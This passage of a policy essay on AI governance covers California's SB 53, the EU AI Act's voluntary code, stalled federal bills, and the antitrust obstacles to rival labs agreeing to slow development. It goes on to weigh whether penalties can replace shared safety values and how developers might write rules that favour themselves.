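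SB 53 makes the Seoul promises enforceable. A large developer now violates the law if it fails to follow its own published framework, and it must publish and justify any major change to that framework within 30 days. The full set of duties applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

However, the law largely lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less, as long as it explains the change. The law also does not require independent audits. The Quantum Space's *AI Safety Oversight* (2026) describes later California proposals that raise the question of who would conduct such audits and by what standards.

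The EU combines a binding law with a voluntary code. Developers must meet the AI Act's requirements whether or not they sign the code, but signing gives them a recognized way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, complaining of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to The Verge Today's *Meta eu ai act code of practice agreement*. This left Meta to prove compliance another way and possibly face closer scrutiny, whereas refusing the Seoul commitments brought no comparable burden.

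Congress has produced much less. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The FRONTIER Act, a House proposal with support from both parties and from OpenAI, would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

Federal testing remains voluntary. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June 2026, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for government review, and the White House urged Meta to do the same. Persuasion may work on a company that wants good relations with the president, but it gives officials no power to stop a release.

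### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

A developer may pause on its own, but agreeing with a rival to pause could be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. European competition law expressly covers agreements to limit technical development.

Good intentions are a weak defense in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Court held that an association cannot justify restraining competition by arguing that competition is harmful. The society's argument closely resembles the case for slowing the AI race.

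Antitrust scrutiny of agreements between competitors is also justified. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case. Companies that agree to develop a technology slowly may be trying to protect the public or to save money at the public's expense.

Some joint measures carry more antitrust risk than others. Competitors can often agree on technical standards or exchange warnings about security flaws, provided they don't use these to fix prices or exclude rivals. A shared safety test is easier to defend than an agreement to delay releases or cap the computing power used in training. The measures that would slow the race most directly are therefore the hardest to adopt without government help.

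That help could take several forms. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust law. Such guidance would help the forum but would not cover a speed limit. Congress could exempt specified safety agreements. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defense under government supervision and gives them a defense against antitrust claims.

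Supervision by a regulator can also protect an institution from antitrust liability. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed the New York Stock Exchange to fix its members' commissions because Congress had given the SEC authority over those rates. A federally supervised standards body might gain similar protection if Congress gave its supervisor the necessary powers. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan has no supervisor, so it would have a much weaker legal defense if it told its members to slow down.

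Legislators could avoid the problem by setting a limit themselves, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. Amodei's November proposal for a legal speed limit would work this way, and it would also bind developers that never wanted to slow down.

### Does enforcement make values unnecessary?

One view is that companies' beliefs no longer matter once rules carry real penalties. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the regulator succeeded after peer pressure had failed, which supports this view. Law can also apply to a newcomer that rejects the industry's values.

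For this to work, the penalty has to be large enough. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two labs, the penalty for cutting corners had to be at least 5 percent of the value of winning before a lab would match a careful rival. If winning were worth $100 billion, that would be $5 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. For a company with $65 billion in annual sales, the EU's maximum would be about $2 billion, and the expected fine would be lower if the company might escape detection. Losing the right to sell a model is a much stronger penalty, because the company loses the value of winning.

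The opposing view is that rules work only where people already accept their purpose. Anthropic has a thin document written to comply with California's SB 53 and a fuller voluntary policy, which a company that cared only about the law could have dropped. Certifying chemical companies' procedures did not measurably reduce their emissions. SB 53 also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but the protection is useful only if someone is willing to speak up.

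How far penalties can replace shared values depends on how precisely a rule can describe the conduct it requires. A rule such as "Report a serious incident within 15 days" works reasonably well on people who dislike it, provided someone can discover the incident. But a tester who doesn't care about the result can satisfy almost any written procedure, so a rule such as "Test the model thoroughly" doesn't work in the same way. Frontier models change so quickly that much important conduct will be hard to specify for some time. Penalties can therefore replace values in getting developers to report incidents and hold back models that fail a clear test, but much less in getting them to look for dangers that nobody has yet written a test for.

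### Rules that suit their authors

The companies best able to write AI rules also have the most to gain from them. They can write rules weak enough for their existing practices to pass, or so demanding that only large companies can comply. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the penalty-free White House accord that Meta then signed (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

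Hassabis tries to limit the second danger by exempting models below the frontier, and California does so with its revenue threshold. These exemptions protect a startup with a small model but do less for a challenger that has just reached the frontier and faces its first review with a fraction of Google's staff. Developers of open models could also struggle if the tests assume that a company can monitor its users or withdraw a model after release. Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board, which should help if they have enough votes to change a test.

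The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, which guards against self-serving ones. The planned AI authority would have no such overseer. Its founders could partly make up for this by publishing draft tests for comment and by giving votes to organizations that bear the risks, such as hospitals, insurers and power grid operators. Those members would have no interest in protecting a developer's lead, and they would give the authority the mix of organizations that a matrix needs.
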